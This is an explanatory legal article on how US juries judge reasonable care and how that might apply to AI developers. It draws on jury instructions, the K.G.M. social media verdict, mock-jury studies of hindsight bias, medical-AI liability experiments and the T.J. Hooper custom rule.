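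Justia's *Negligence*, a list of California's jury instructions, includes one on custom (what companies in an industry usually do) and one on the caution that dangerous situations require. In an AI case, a developer whose safeguards matched its rivals' would probably ask for the instruction on custom, and an injured plaintiff would probably ask for the one on dangerous situations.

### What California and New York tell jurors

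The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) lists what a plaintiff must prove: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The list leaves out duty because the judge decides whether a duty existed.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm to others or oneself. A person can be negligent by acting or by failing to act, if a reasonably careful person in the same situation would have behaved differently. The instruction ends by telling jurors that they "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

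The jury instruction is about 80 words long. It gives no formula or list of precautions, and it does not mention the likelihood of harm, its severity or the cost of preventing it. The notes underneath, which are for judges and lawyers, quote a California Supreme Court ruling that care must be "commensurate with the risk posed by the conduct". Jurors do not hear this unless the judge adds something like it.

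California's instructions are more specific for some activities. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) requires drivers to keep a lookout and control their speed. The Council's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), which covers property owners, lists factors for jurors to consider, including the property's location and how likely someone was to come onto it.

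The state also has an instruction for negligent product design, No. 1221, under which jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. A plaintiff who treated an AI model as a badly designed product could therefore put the Hand factors explicitly before a jury. Under No. 401 alone, jurors would have to think of these factors themselves or hear about them from the lawyers.

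New York's general instruction, as Kelley and Wendt reprint it, similarly defines negligence as "lack of ordinary care", measured against what a reasonably prudent person would have done under the same circumstances. Under a second New York instruction, people are responsible for the results of their conduct only "if the risk of injury is reasonably foreseeable", a condition that No. 401 lacks. They are negligent if they acted unreasonably given what a prudent person could have foreseen.

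This difference could affect a case about a new kind of AI accident. In New York, the developer's lawyer could argue that nobody could have seen the accident coming, and point to a sentence in the judge's instructions for support. In California, the lawyer could make the same argument, but No. 401 would not prompt the jurors to consider it.

Michigan is unusually explicit about how much it leaves to the jury. Its judges tell jurors that "the law does not say" what a reasonably careful person would do, and add, "That is for you to decide." New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10A* explains that a reasonably prudent person is neither the most cautious person nor an unusually bold one.

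Small changes in wording can alter the test. A few states compare the defendant with an "ordinarily careful" person. Kelley and Wendt object that such a person is careful only most of the time, so jurors may excuse a lapse because they can imagine making it themselves.

### Costs are mostly left out

Kelley and Wendt found pattern jury instructions on negligence in 48 states. They counted Texas and West Virginia as having none, although Texas Bar Practice's *Negligence and Ordinary Care* (2025) now contains one for Texas. Most of the 48 define negligence through ordinary or reasonable care, and define that care through an imaginary careful or prudent person. In four states (Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Wisconsin), the definition itself refers to unreasonable conduct in the face of a foreseeable risk.

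Only Louisiana's instruction sets out a cost-benefit test, and judges there may omit it. The test lets jurors weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the social value of the defendant's activity and the wisdom of carrying it out as the defendant did. An AI developer might welcome this wording because jurors could consider a model's benefits to all its users.

Kelley and Wendt conclude from their survey that jurors who hear the usual instructions will ask how careful people in their community behave rather than run a cost-benefit analysis. This is a sensible reading of the texts, but it is only a reading, since they knew of no study that had tested what the instructions mean to jurors. The survey covered general negligence instructions, so it does not rule out cost-benefit balancing in product cases.

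Costs can still matter at trial when the jury instructions leave them out. Lawyers can argue that a precaution was cheap or extremely expensive, and judges can consider costs when they decide whether a reasonable jury could have found a breach. Grady's *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) treats cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries can decide about breach, even though the instructions are very general.

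This generality has a historical reason. In the eighteenth century, English judges began to review the facts of jury trials more closely, which could have turned the law into a huge collection of specific rules. According to Kelley and Wendt, the general standard of the reasonable man prevented this. Judges no longer had to decide whether particular conduct was negligent, only whether a jury could reasonably think so.

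### When the judge gets the wording wrong

A judge who tells jurors specifically what reasonable care requires can cause a retrial. In *Case v. Consumers Power* (2000), a Michigan case about stray voltage, the trial judge told jurors that the electricity company had a duty to inspect and repair its wires. According to the Institute of Continuing Legal Education's *Negligence* (2015), the state's supreme court held that this instruction was an error serious enough to overturn the result. Seven years earlier, the same court had approved that standard of conduct in a case about high-voltage electricity.

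The two rulings suggest that a judge can name a precaution only when the danger makes it plainly necessary. A Michigan judge would be taking a risk by telling jurors that a reasonable AI developer must hire outside testers, at least until courts have much more experience with such cases.

An instruction about a defendant's expertise can also be wrong. In a 2014 New York case, the plaintiff argued that Volvo should have fitted a device to stop a car from starting in gear. The trial judge gave the jury an instruction on special skill and knowledge, under which Volvo was negligent if it had failed to use its skill as a carmaker (Marshall Dennehey, 2014). New York's highest court held that this was reversible error. The instruction was for malpractice cases against defendants such as doctors and lawyers, and the court knew of "no basis for including automobile manufacturers in that category"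 (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2014).

In *Dakter*, the Wisconsin case about the professional truck driver, the court upheld the jury instruction because it kept the general standard and treated the driver's special knowledge as one of the circumstances. A plaintiff who wants jurors to consider an AI developer's expertise would do well to request that wording, especially in New York.

Specific wording can also decide a case by narrowing what jurors have to argue about. In *Faverty v. McDonald's Restaurants of Oregon*, a teenage employee fell asleep while driving home from a late shift, his second in 24 hours, and hit a truck, seriously injuring its driver. The judge asked the jury whether McDonald's had been negligent in working him "more hours than was reasonable" when it should have known he would drive and be a hazard to others. Some jurors said afterwards that this instruction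 had forced them to find for the truck driver.

The legal scholar Neal Feigenson doubts this, because the jurors still had to decide how many hours were reasonable. Kelley and Wendt find the jurors' account more convincing. The instruction required the jurors to accept that McDonald's owed other road users some care when it set its employees' hours. After that, giving a teenager two shifts in a day was hard to defend.

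### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The instructions and verdict forms in a recent social media case show how much a jury can decide with very little guidance. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She argued that features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and constant notifications had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, so only Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, faced a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026.

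The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had to keep the design of the platforms separate from the posts and videos on them, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. In a November 2025 order, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let Meta argue that content had caused the plaintiff's injuries. But the plaintiff had evidence that the features themselves had caused them, so the dispute went to the jury.

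Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, quotes parts of the jury instructions. Jurors could hold a company liable only for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of its platform, not for allowing or recommending third-party content.

This limited what the companies could tell the jury about their precautions. According to MLex, Kuhl warned Meta's lawyers not to ask the head of Instagram about its efforts against bullying, because she would then have to let the plaintiff present evidence that the companies had been careless about content.

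Each company had its own verdict form, with the same seven questions. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked the jurors, in substance:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was its negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was or was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
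4. Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would "a reasonable platform designer or operator" in similar circumstances have warned users or explained how to use the platform safely?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to every question on both forms. The first question used the single word "negligent" to cover the whole issue of careful design. The jurors did not have to identify which feature made Instagram too dangerous or what change would have made it safe enough. Some may have objected mainly to infinite scrolling and others to notifications, and the form did not require them to agree.

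The sixth question was about one precaution, a warning, and it gave the jurors a more specific comparison, with a company in the same business. But a "yes" did not establish what the warning should have said or how prominent it should have been.

The jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days. California required nine of the 12 jurors to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies, Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making their shares $2.1 million and $900,000. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

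Critics attacked the principle behind the verdict. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes, objected that all media try to keep their audiences, and that television series and novels use cliffhangers to do so. One possible answer is that K.G.M. was a young child when she started using the products. Another is that her lawyers produced internal documents in which executives discussed the products' addictive effects on children. The jury may have relied on either point, but its verdict form contains only ticks and a signature, so a company cannot learn from it where acceptable persuasion ends.

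On 9 June 2026, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that the design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She ruled that the jury had enough evidence for its conclusion, not that every careful company would have designed its platform differently.

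Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube filed one on 13 July. Both companies say the verdict conflicts with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech, and Calvert expects Section 230 to be a central issue. The court could therefore issue an important ruling on when platforms are immune from suit while saying almost nothing about what reasonable design requires.

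### What one verdict is worth

A jury's verdict decides the case in front of it but does not create a precedent, so the next jury to hear about infinite scrolling may find the feature reasonable. Kelley and Wendt call the jury a "one-shot decision maker" because it disbands after its verdict and another jury can judge virtually identical conduct differently.

Holmes, who defended the objective test in 1881, thought that judges would learn from juries which kinds of conduct people considered dangerous, and would then replace the general standard with specific rules. Kelley and Wendt found no support for his theory in the pattern instructions. California's notes list judicial decisions, statutes and regulations as things that can settle what a reasonable person would do in a particular situation, but they don't list jury verdicts.

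Verdicts still affect what companies pay. K.G.M.'s case was one of a few bellwethers, which are test cases chosen from thousands of similar lawsuits. Bellwether verdicts give lawyers on both sides an idea of how juries respond to the evidence, which helps them estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

After the verdict, companies wanted to avoid another. By the end of June, YouTube and TikTok had settled with a Florida teenager whose case was due for trial in July (Stan, *TikTok settles second addiction case*, 2026). All four companies also settled with two teenagers, from Illinois and Mississippi, whose claims were due to be tried together in November, though Meta and Snap did so only after jury selection had begun (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026). Because the terms are confidential, the lawyers on both sides now know more about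 how much such a claim settles for, but the public has learned nothing more about what careful design involves.

Verdicts may also change how companies behave, though the evidence so far consists mostly of lawyers' advice. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) recommended that platforms review features that plaintiffs might call addictive and record the safety reasons for their design choices. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* quotes a lawyer, Amy Mushahwar, who extended the warning to generative AI companies, saying they need "the engineering pipelines to prove the policies". A developer could follow this advice without making its product safer. But written reasons would give a later jury more to judge, and an engineer who has to write them down may notice that they are weak.

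### AI safety laws that bypass the jury

People injured by an AI system cannot themselves bring a claim before a jury under most AI safety statutes. Only the Attorney General can sue under California's SB 53, and the same was true of Colorado's AI Act as passed in 2024 and of the duty of care in SB 1047. New York's amended RAISE Act also relies on public enforcement.

A suit by an attorney general can still reach a jury. New Mexico's Attorney General sued Meta, and the day before the K.G.M. verdict, jurors there found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law. They imposed $375 million in penalties, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. The state also asked the court to declare Meta's conduct a public nuisance and order changes such as effective age checks. According to Crowell & Moring, that part went to a judge alone.

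The division reflects an old distinction between legal and equitable relief. Money damages are the usual legal remedy, and when they are sought, either side can generally ask for a jury. Injunctions are equitable, so judges decide whether to grant them. If SB 1047 had become law and the Attorney General had tried to block a model's release, a judge would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

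Civil penalties are harder to classify. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, even when the government seeks penalties. A court could apply similar reasoning to SB 53. A judge would then decide whether a developer's false statement about safety was "reasonable under the circumstances", and would normally give reasons that other developers could read.

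Regulators enforce the EU's AI Act and judges hear appeals, so juries have no role. The duty of care that the US Senate is discussing would also start with an official, the commerce secretary.

An American jury is therefore most likely to assess an AI developer's care in an ordinary negligence suit brought by an injured person. In California, the jurors would probably hear No. 401 or the product design instruction, neither of which was written with AI in mind.

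## How do jurors decide what was reasonable?

Experiments can test Kelley and Wendt's prediction that jurors will think about how careful people behave rather than weigh costs against benefits. Researchers typically give members of the public a short account of an accident, vary one or two details at random, and compare their judgments.

### Between the average and the ideal

"Reasonable" could mean what people usually do, what they ideally would do, or something in between. Three online experiments from 2018 compared these readings by asking people about quantities. In the first, 48 people gave a reasonable amount for each of 20 things, such as hours of television watched in a day and lies told in a week. Other people had already estimated the average and ideal amounts. For 17 of the 20 items, the mean amount given as reasonable fell between the average and ideal amounts.

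In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining they were on a jury, and the mean fell in between for 18 items. The third experiment had 217 participants and 13 items closer to real disputes, such as the share of profits spent on safety features. Eleven of the 13 fell in between, whether or not participants imagined being jurors.

Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes from research of this kind that the ordinary notion of reasonableness is an intermediate standard, partly about what people do and partly about what they should do. He thinks the evidence counts against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test. Jaeger (2021) tested the economic reading against the empirical one and found that people's judgments followed what others tend to do more closely than what would maximise welfare. This evidence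 supports Kelley and Wendt's prediction fairly well.

The 2018 results are group means, so they may hide disagreement. A mean can fall between the average and the ideal because each person gave an answer between the two, or because some people answered with the average and others with the ideal, which would lead to an argument on a jury.

Under a standard between average and ideal, an AI developer that is no worse than its rivals may still fall short if jurors believe the whole industry should do better. Jurors are unlikely to demand perfection, though. Unlike with television, most people know very little about safety testing, so jurors in an AI case would have to learn from the witnesses what is average.

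### Judging a flood after it has happened

Jurors are supposed to judge a defendant by what it could have known at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city's new drawbridge. The bridge stood unused in winter, when ice or a loose boat could jam beneath it and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise it in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage.

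Twenty-five students heard the story as a planning hearing, before any flood, and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard it as a trial. In their version, the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions. The students were also told that, under the Hand formula, the city should have an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, because 10% of $1 million is $100,000.

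At the hearing, 24% of the students wanted the operator, but 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not having one. The students at the trial also estimated a higher probability of a flood, although the judge had told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless. Hindsight bias leads a juror to overestimate how predictable the flood was, while a juror with outcome bias may judge the probability correctly and still blame the city.

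Some of the gap in the drawbridge experiment may have other causes. People tend to think about blame at a trial and about a budget at a planning hearing. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the plaintiff's burden of proof, and including it might have helped the city. Students who sided against the city at the trial gave an average estimate of about 18%, hardly more than the 16% given by those who wanted the operator at the hearing. Some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked an estimate above or below 10% to match it.

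*Hindsight Evidence* argues that jurors can sometimes properly treat an outcome as evidence of how likely an event was, or how well someone made a decision. Suppose a juror starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the chance is 15%, so the juror should now give that figure odds of three to one. The juror's overall estimate rises from 10% to 12.5%, which is enough to change the verdict. But the city did not have that evidence when it decided, so a fair juror has to ask whether it could have found out in some other way that the risk was 15%.

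A catastrophic AI risk is harder to judge than the drawbridge, because its probability may be tiny and nobody agrees on it. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi 2000), almost 500 jury-eligible people judged a series of accidents. They made particularly large errors in applying negligence rules when a small probability went with a large loss. A sample of state judges did better, but Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* found that judges also showed a form of hindsight bias and made systematic errors about small-probability, large-loss events. Having a judge decide would probably reduce these errors without eliminating them.

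The timing of a case may matter more than who decides it. If SB 1047 had become law, a judge, like the students at the planning hearing, might have had to decide whether precautions were reasonable when nothing had yet gone wrong. A jury in a negligence suit would judge the same precautions after a disaster. If the experiment's results hold for real cases, the developer could win the first case and lose the second on the same evidence.

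### Companies that price the risk

Even if jurors do not weigh costs against benefits themselves, they might respect a company that did. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) describes two of his experiments on this with jury-eligible adults. In the first, 489 people read about a carmaker that had not redesigned an electrical system, although the change would have prevented ten expected deaths. It would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much. The second experiment, with 206 people, varied how the company had used and defended its cost-benefit analysis.

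| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the sum courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the federal road safety agency's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
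| Analysis defended as part of a programme that had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is surprising because the median award nearly tripled, even though the company had used the government's own method and valued lives almost four times as highly as in the second row. Viscusi suspects that the company's $3 million figure served as an anchor, so people who wanted to teach the company to value safety more had to choose a much higher number.

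He regards this as a failure by the jurors, and Viscusi argues in *Corporate risk analysis* that liability should depend on the safety choice a company makes, not on whether it calculated the costs and benefits. On the company's figures, the redesign would have cost $40 million to save lives worth $30 million, so leaving it out was not negligent. But by 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million. At that value, the benefit would be $91 million, and the redesign would be well worth its cost even after allowing for inflation. People who felt that the company had set the value of a life too low were closer to the government's later view than the company was.

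Real juries have reacted in much the same way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after a crash in which six people in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Viscusi calculated that a realistic value for a life would have raised the benefit to about $77 a car, so a proper analysis would have favored moving the tank.

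His account of the Ford Pinto also differs from the usual one. Ford prepared its notorious calculation in response to a proposed regulation, and it dealt with fires when cars rolled over. The case that made it famous was about a rear-end collision, but the plaintiffs' lawyers still used the calculation to portray Ford as not caring whether its customers died.

Viscusi measured punitive damages after other courts had settled compensation, so his results don't show whether a cost-benefit analysis makes jurors more likely to find negligence. MacCoun replied to Viscusi in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result was unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert rejected the case for reform that Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie had based on similar research.

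The questionnaire also differed from a trial. Participants answered alone after reading a few paragraphs, whereas the jurors in K.G.M.'s case deliberated for more than 40 hours. Deliberation does not always moderate people's judgments, however. In mock-jury experiments on punitive damages, groups have awarded larger and less predictable sums than individuals did.

### Doctors who overrule an AI system

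In experiments on medical AI, participants judge a doctor who used the system, not the company that built it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. They excluded all but 1,356, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital used routinely had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

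Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with a final sample of 1,202 US adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the mean ratings from both experiments.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI system's advice | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 |
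| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI system raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Legal scholars had expected the reverse, because malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care. In the survey three years later, both effects were still positive but less than half as large, at 0.42 for following the AI system and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. These smaller effects roughly cancelled out when the system recommended an unusual dose, so a doctor gained no clear protection by either accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

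Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors were at least as favourable to the AI system. They gave similar ratings to accepting its advice whether or not the dose was standard.

Hindsight may explain part of the apparent advantage of following the advice. Every version of the scenario ended in harm, so a doctor who rejected the advice turned out to have rejected good advice. That design is realistic, since patients who recover seldom sue.

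Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern with radiologists in a 2025 experiment. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50% when the system had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that missing something an AI system has found "could be worse" for radiologists than missing it without AI.

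People were more lenient when they learned that the AI system often raised false alarms or that the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice. When the researchers disclosed that half of the system's alarms were false, the share blaming the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In a 2026 follow-up that Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports, 75% found fault with a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI system had flagged it, but 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the diagnosis was equally wrong in both cases. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second look would also reduce blame when the AI system misses the problem.

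Applying these numbers about radiologists to AI developers takes some guesswork. But developers also receive warnings, from their own safety tests and from automated monitors, and decide whether to act on them. Jurors would probably judge a developer more harshly for overruling an alarm than if there had been no alarm, and they would probably want to know how often the alarm had been wrong before.

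### Language models as stand-in jurors

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some legal scholars have tried using language models instead. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on ordinary people's judgments, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. As in the human studies, social conformity affected the models' negligence judgments more than cost-benefit analysis did. The models also reproduced some odder human judgments, such as that hidden fees in a contract are more enforceable than fair. Arbel suggests that, within limits, such models could become a kind of dictionary for what people consider reasonable.

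AI models' judgments of what is reasonable match people's only loosely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 500 people who judged the same scenarios. The models' answers often fell within the range of human answers, but their distribution was measurably different. Their answers favoured the government and corporations more than people's did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated.

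A developer that used a language model to predict how a jury would see its safeguards would therefore tend to get an overly reassuring prediction. The models may also have been trained on the published experiments, which would make it easier for them to reproduce those results than to predict a new verdict. They could still help a company find arguments its staff have missed.

### Writing a risk down and releasing anyway

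Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer writes down the risk and considers a further safeguard, but rejects it as too costly. It then releases the model, and an attack follows.

The document proves that the developer foresaw the danger, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove it another way. In a Georgia case about GM's fuel tanks, the jurors a reporter interviewed kept repeating "they knew". Hindsight would make the developer's probability estimate look too low, and a dollar value for the expected harm could anchor a punitive award.

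Some companies have responded by controlling what their staff write. GM told employees to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in reports. The company then took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to 13 deaths. Viscusi thinks fear of litigation probably helped create this culture, though he concedes that nobody has established the link. Even by GM's count of deaths, the recall would have saved lives worth $118 million, at $9.1 million each, for an estimated cost of $100 million.

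Avoiding risk analysis is a poor strategy for a company. In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. A large frontier developer in California also has to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, so it cannot plausibly claim that it never considered them.

In the experiments, the carmaker did best when it could point to earlier analyses that had led to real improvements and explain that it had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. The radiologist did better after looking twice. A developer would probably do better if its files showed that it had investigated the alarm again, recorded how reliable the test was, and sometimes delayed or changed a release because of such findings. A memo that only compares the cost of a safeguard with the cost of the expected deaths is likely to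 hurt the developer's case, whatever value it puts on a life.

### Changing what jurors hear

The easiest remedy for hindsight bias would be a better jury instruction, and Kamin and Rachlinski tested one. For 25 of the students at the trial, the judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine an operator sitting in a booth all winter with nothing to do. This made almost no difference, with 56% holding the city liable compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Similarly, in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions he gave them that were meant to produce economically efficient awards.

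Kamin and Rachlinski point out that techniques that have reduced the bias in other experiments required participants to state reasons why something else could have happened, rather than only listen. A verdict form could similarly require jurors to write down other possible outcomes before they answer the question about negligence. This would take longer than the form in K.G.M.'s case, which jurors completed with ticks, and it would need to be tested on groups that deliberate before anyone should assume that it works.

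A more drastic remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careful before they learn what happened. Courts often try liability and damages separately, but Kamin and Rachlinski describe splitting a trial to hide the outcome as unprecedented. Jurors would still guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong, and if an AI disaster had made the news, they would already know what happened.

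Viscusi would instead change the rules of evidence. A company's risk analysis would be protected if it followed federal methods, used the Department of Transportation's value for a life, and found that a safety feature failed the test. The company could then show the analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the company still left it out, the analysis would have no protection. This would reward companies for analyzing risk in writing. It suits carmakers, who have decades of crash statistics to use. An AI developer would have to supply its own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and a low enough estimate would make almost any safeguard fail the test.

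## Do industry practice and a company's own safety policy set the standard?

Jurors who know little about AI safety testing need a benchmark. They could use industry custom or the developer's own safety policy. American courts generally let juries consider both, but neither settles what reasonable care required.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges full of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge before New York. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank after its crew had got off. Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard government weather forecasts by radio. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radios, one of them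 home-made, but neither worked properly, so they heard no forecasts.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner argued that it had no duty to carry a radio. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), disagreed. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and Coxe found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". On that view, the owner had fallen below industry custom.

Learned Hand heard the appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), 15 years before he wrote his formula in *Carroll Towing*. He looked at what owners did rather than at what tugs had on board. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest relied on their crews for them. The owner could therefore say that it had done what nearly every other owner did, but Hand still ruled against it. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in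 the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must make the final decision about what care requires.

The evidence at trial showed that tugs commonly carried radios, but that most owners had failed to provide those radios and keep them working. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as though tugs normally went without radios, as people often do.

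Hand also remarked that when some have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack". The facts of the case support a narrow reading of this remark, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could not easily escape a storm once it had begun. Read literally, the remark would make every safeguard that one company tries a duty for all its rivals.

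The modern rule follows Hand. Under the third Restatement, complying with custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. California judges tell jurors that customs are only factors to consider.

### Why doctors have had a different rule

Malpractice law, which governs negligence by doctors, lawyers and some other professionals, has traditionally given custom much more weight. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that jurors in such a case decide whether the defendant departed from customary practice and may not second-guess the custom itself. Expert witnesses usually have to establish what the custom is. If the profession is divided, a doctor can safely follow a recognised minority school. The resulting standard may be stricter or more lenient than the one a jury would have chosen.

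American courts have gradually loosened this rule in medicine. *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026) analyses the American Law Institute's new Restatement on medical malpractice, which defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Under this definition, what doctors usually do is only evidence of reasonable care, so following a common practice no longer protects a doctor if doctors themselves consider it poor. But many states still instruct juries on custom, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) predicts that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

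Judges have occasionally found a profession's standard practice negligent. In *Helling v. Carey*, a Washington court found eye doctors negligent in a case about glaucoma screening, even though they had done what every other eye doctor did. The new Restatement does not go that far. In its example with similar facts, a patient who offers a common-sense argument about costs and benefits but no expert witness loses.

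### Should AI developers count as professionals?

If courts treated AI developers like doctors, industry custom would largely set the standard of care. Choi thinks this treatment suits an occupation when uncertain science forces its practitioners to rely on judgment, some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when they work well, and society cannot do without the service. Under those conditions, jurors would too easily blame a practitioner for bad luck.

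AI development partly meets the first condition. Developers choose the learning algorithm, its initial settings and the training data, often by trial and error, and the training process then configures the model automatically. Choi thinks experts could eventually agree on much of this work, more than they could in conventional software. The second condition is easier to meet, because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong.

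Choi doubted the third. In 2024 he compared AI to early aviation, which the first Restatement classed as ultrahazardous in 1938, so operators had to pay for crash damage even if they had been careful. He preferred similar strict liability for AI until people came to depend on it. After that, courts could apply the malpractice standard to matters of expert judgment and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts agreed on a baseline. This part of his argument may be going out of date quickly, since Sharma (2025) already said AI was everywhere.

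Later in 2024, Choi was more sympathetic to using custom straight away. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) suggests that practices are changing too fast, and vary too much between uses, for a single standard of reasonableness. Under the malpractice rule, experts would have to describe the industry's customs in open court, and developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

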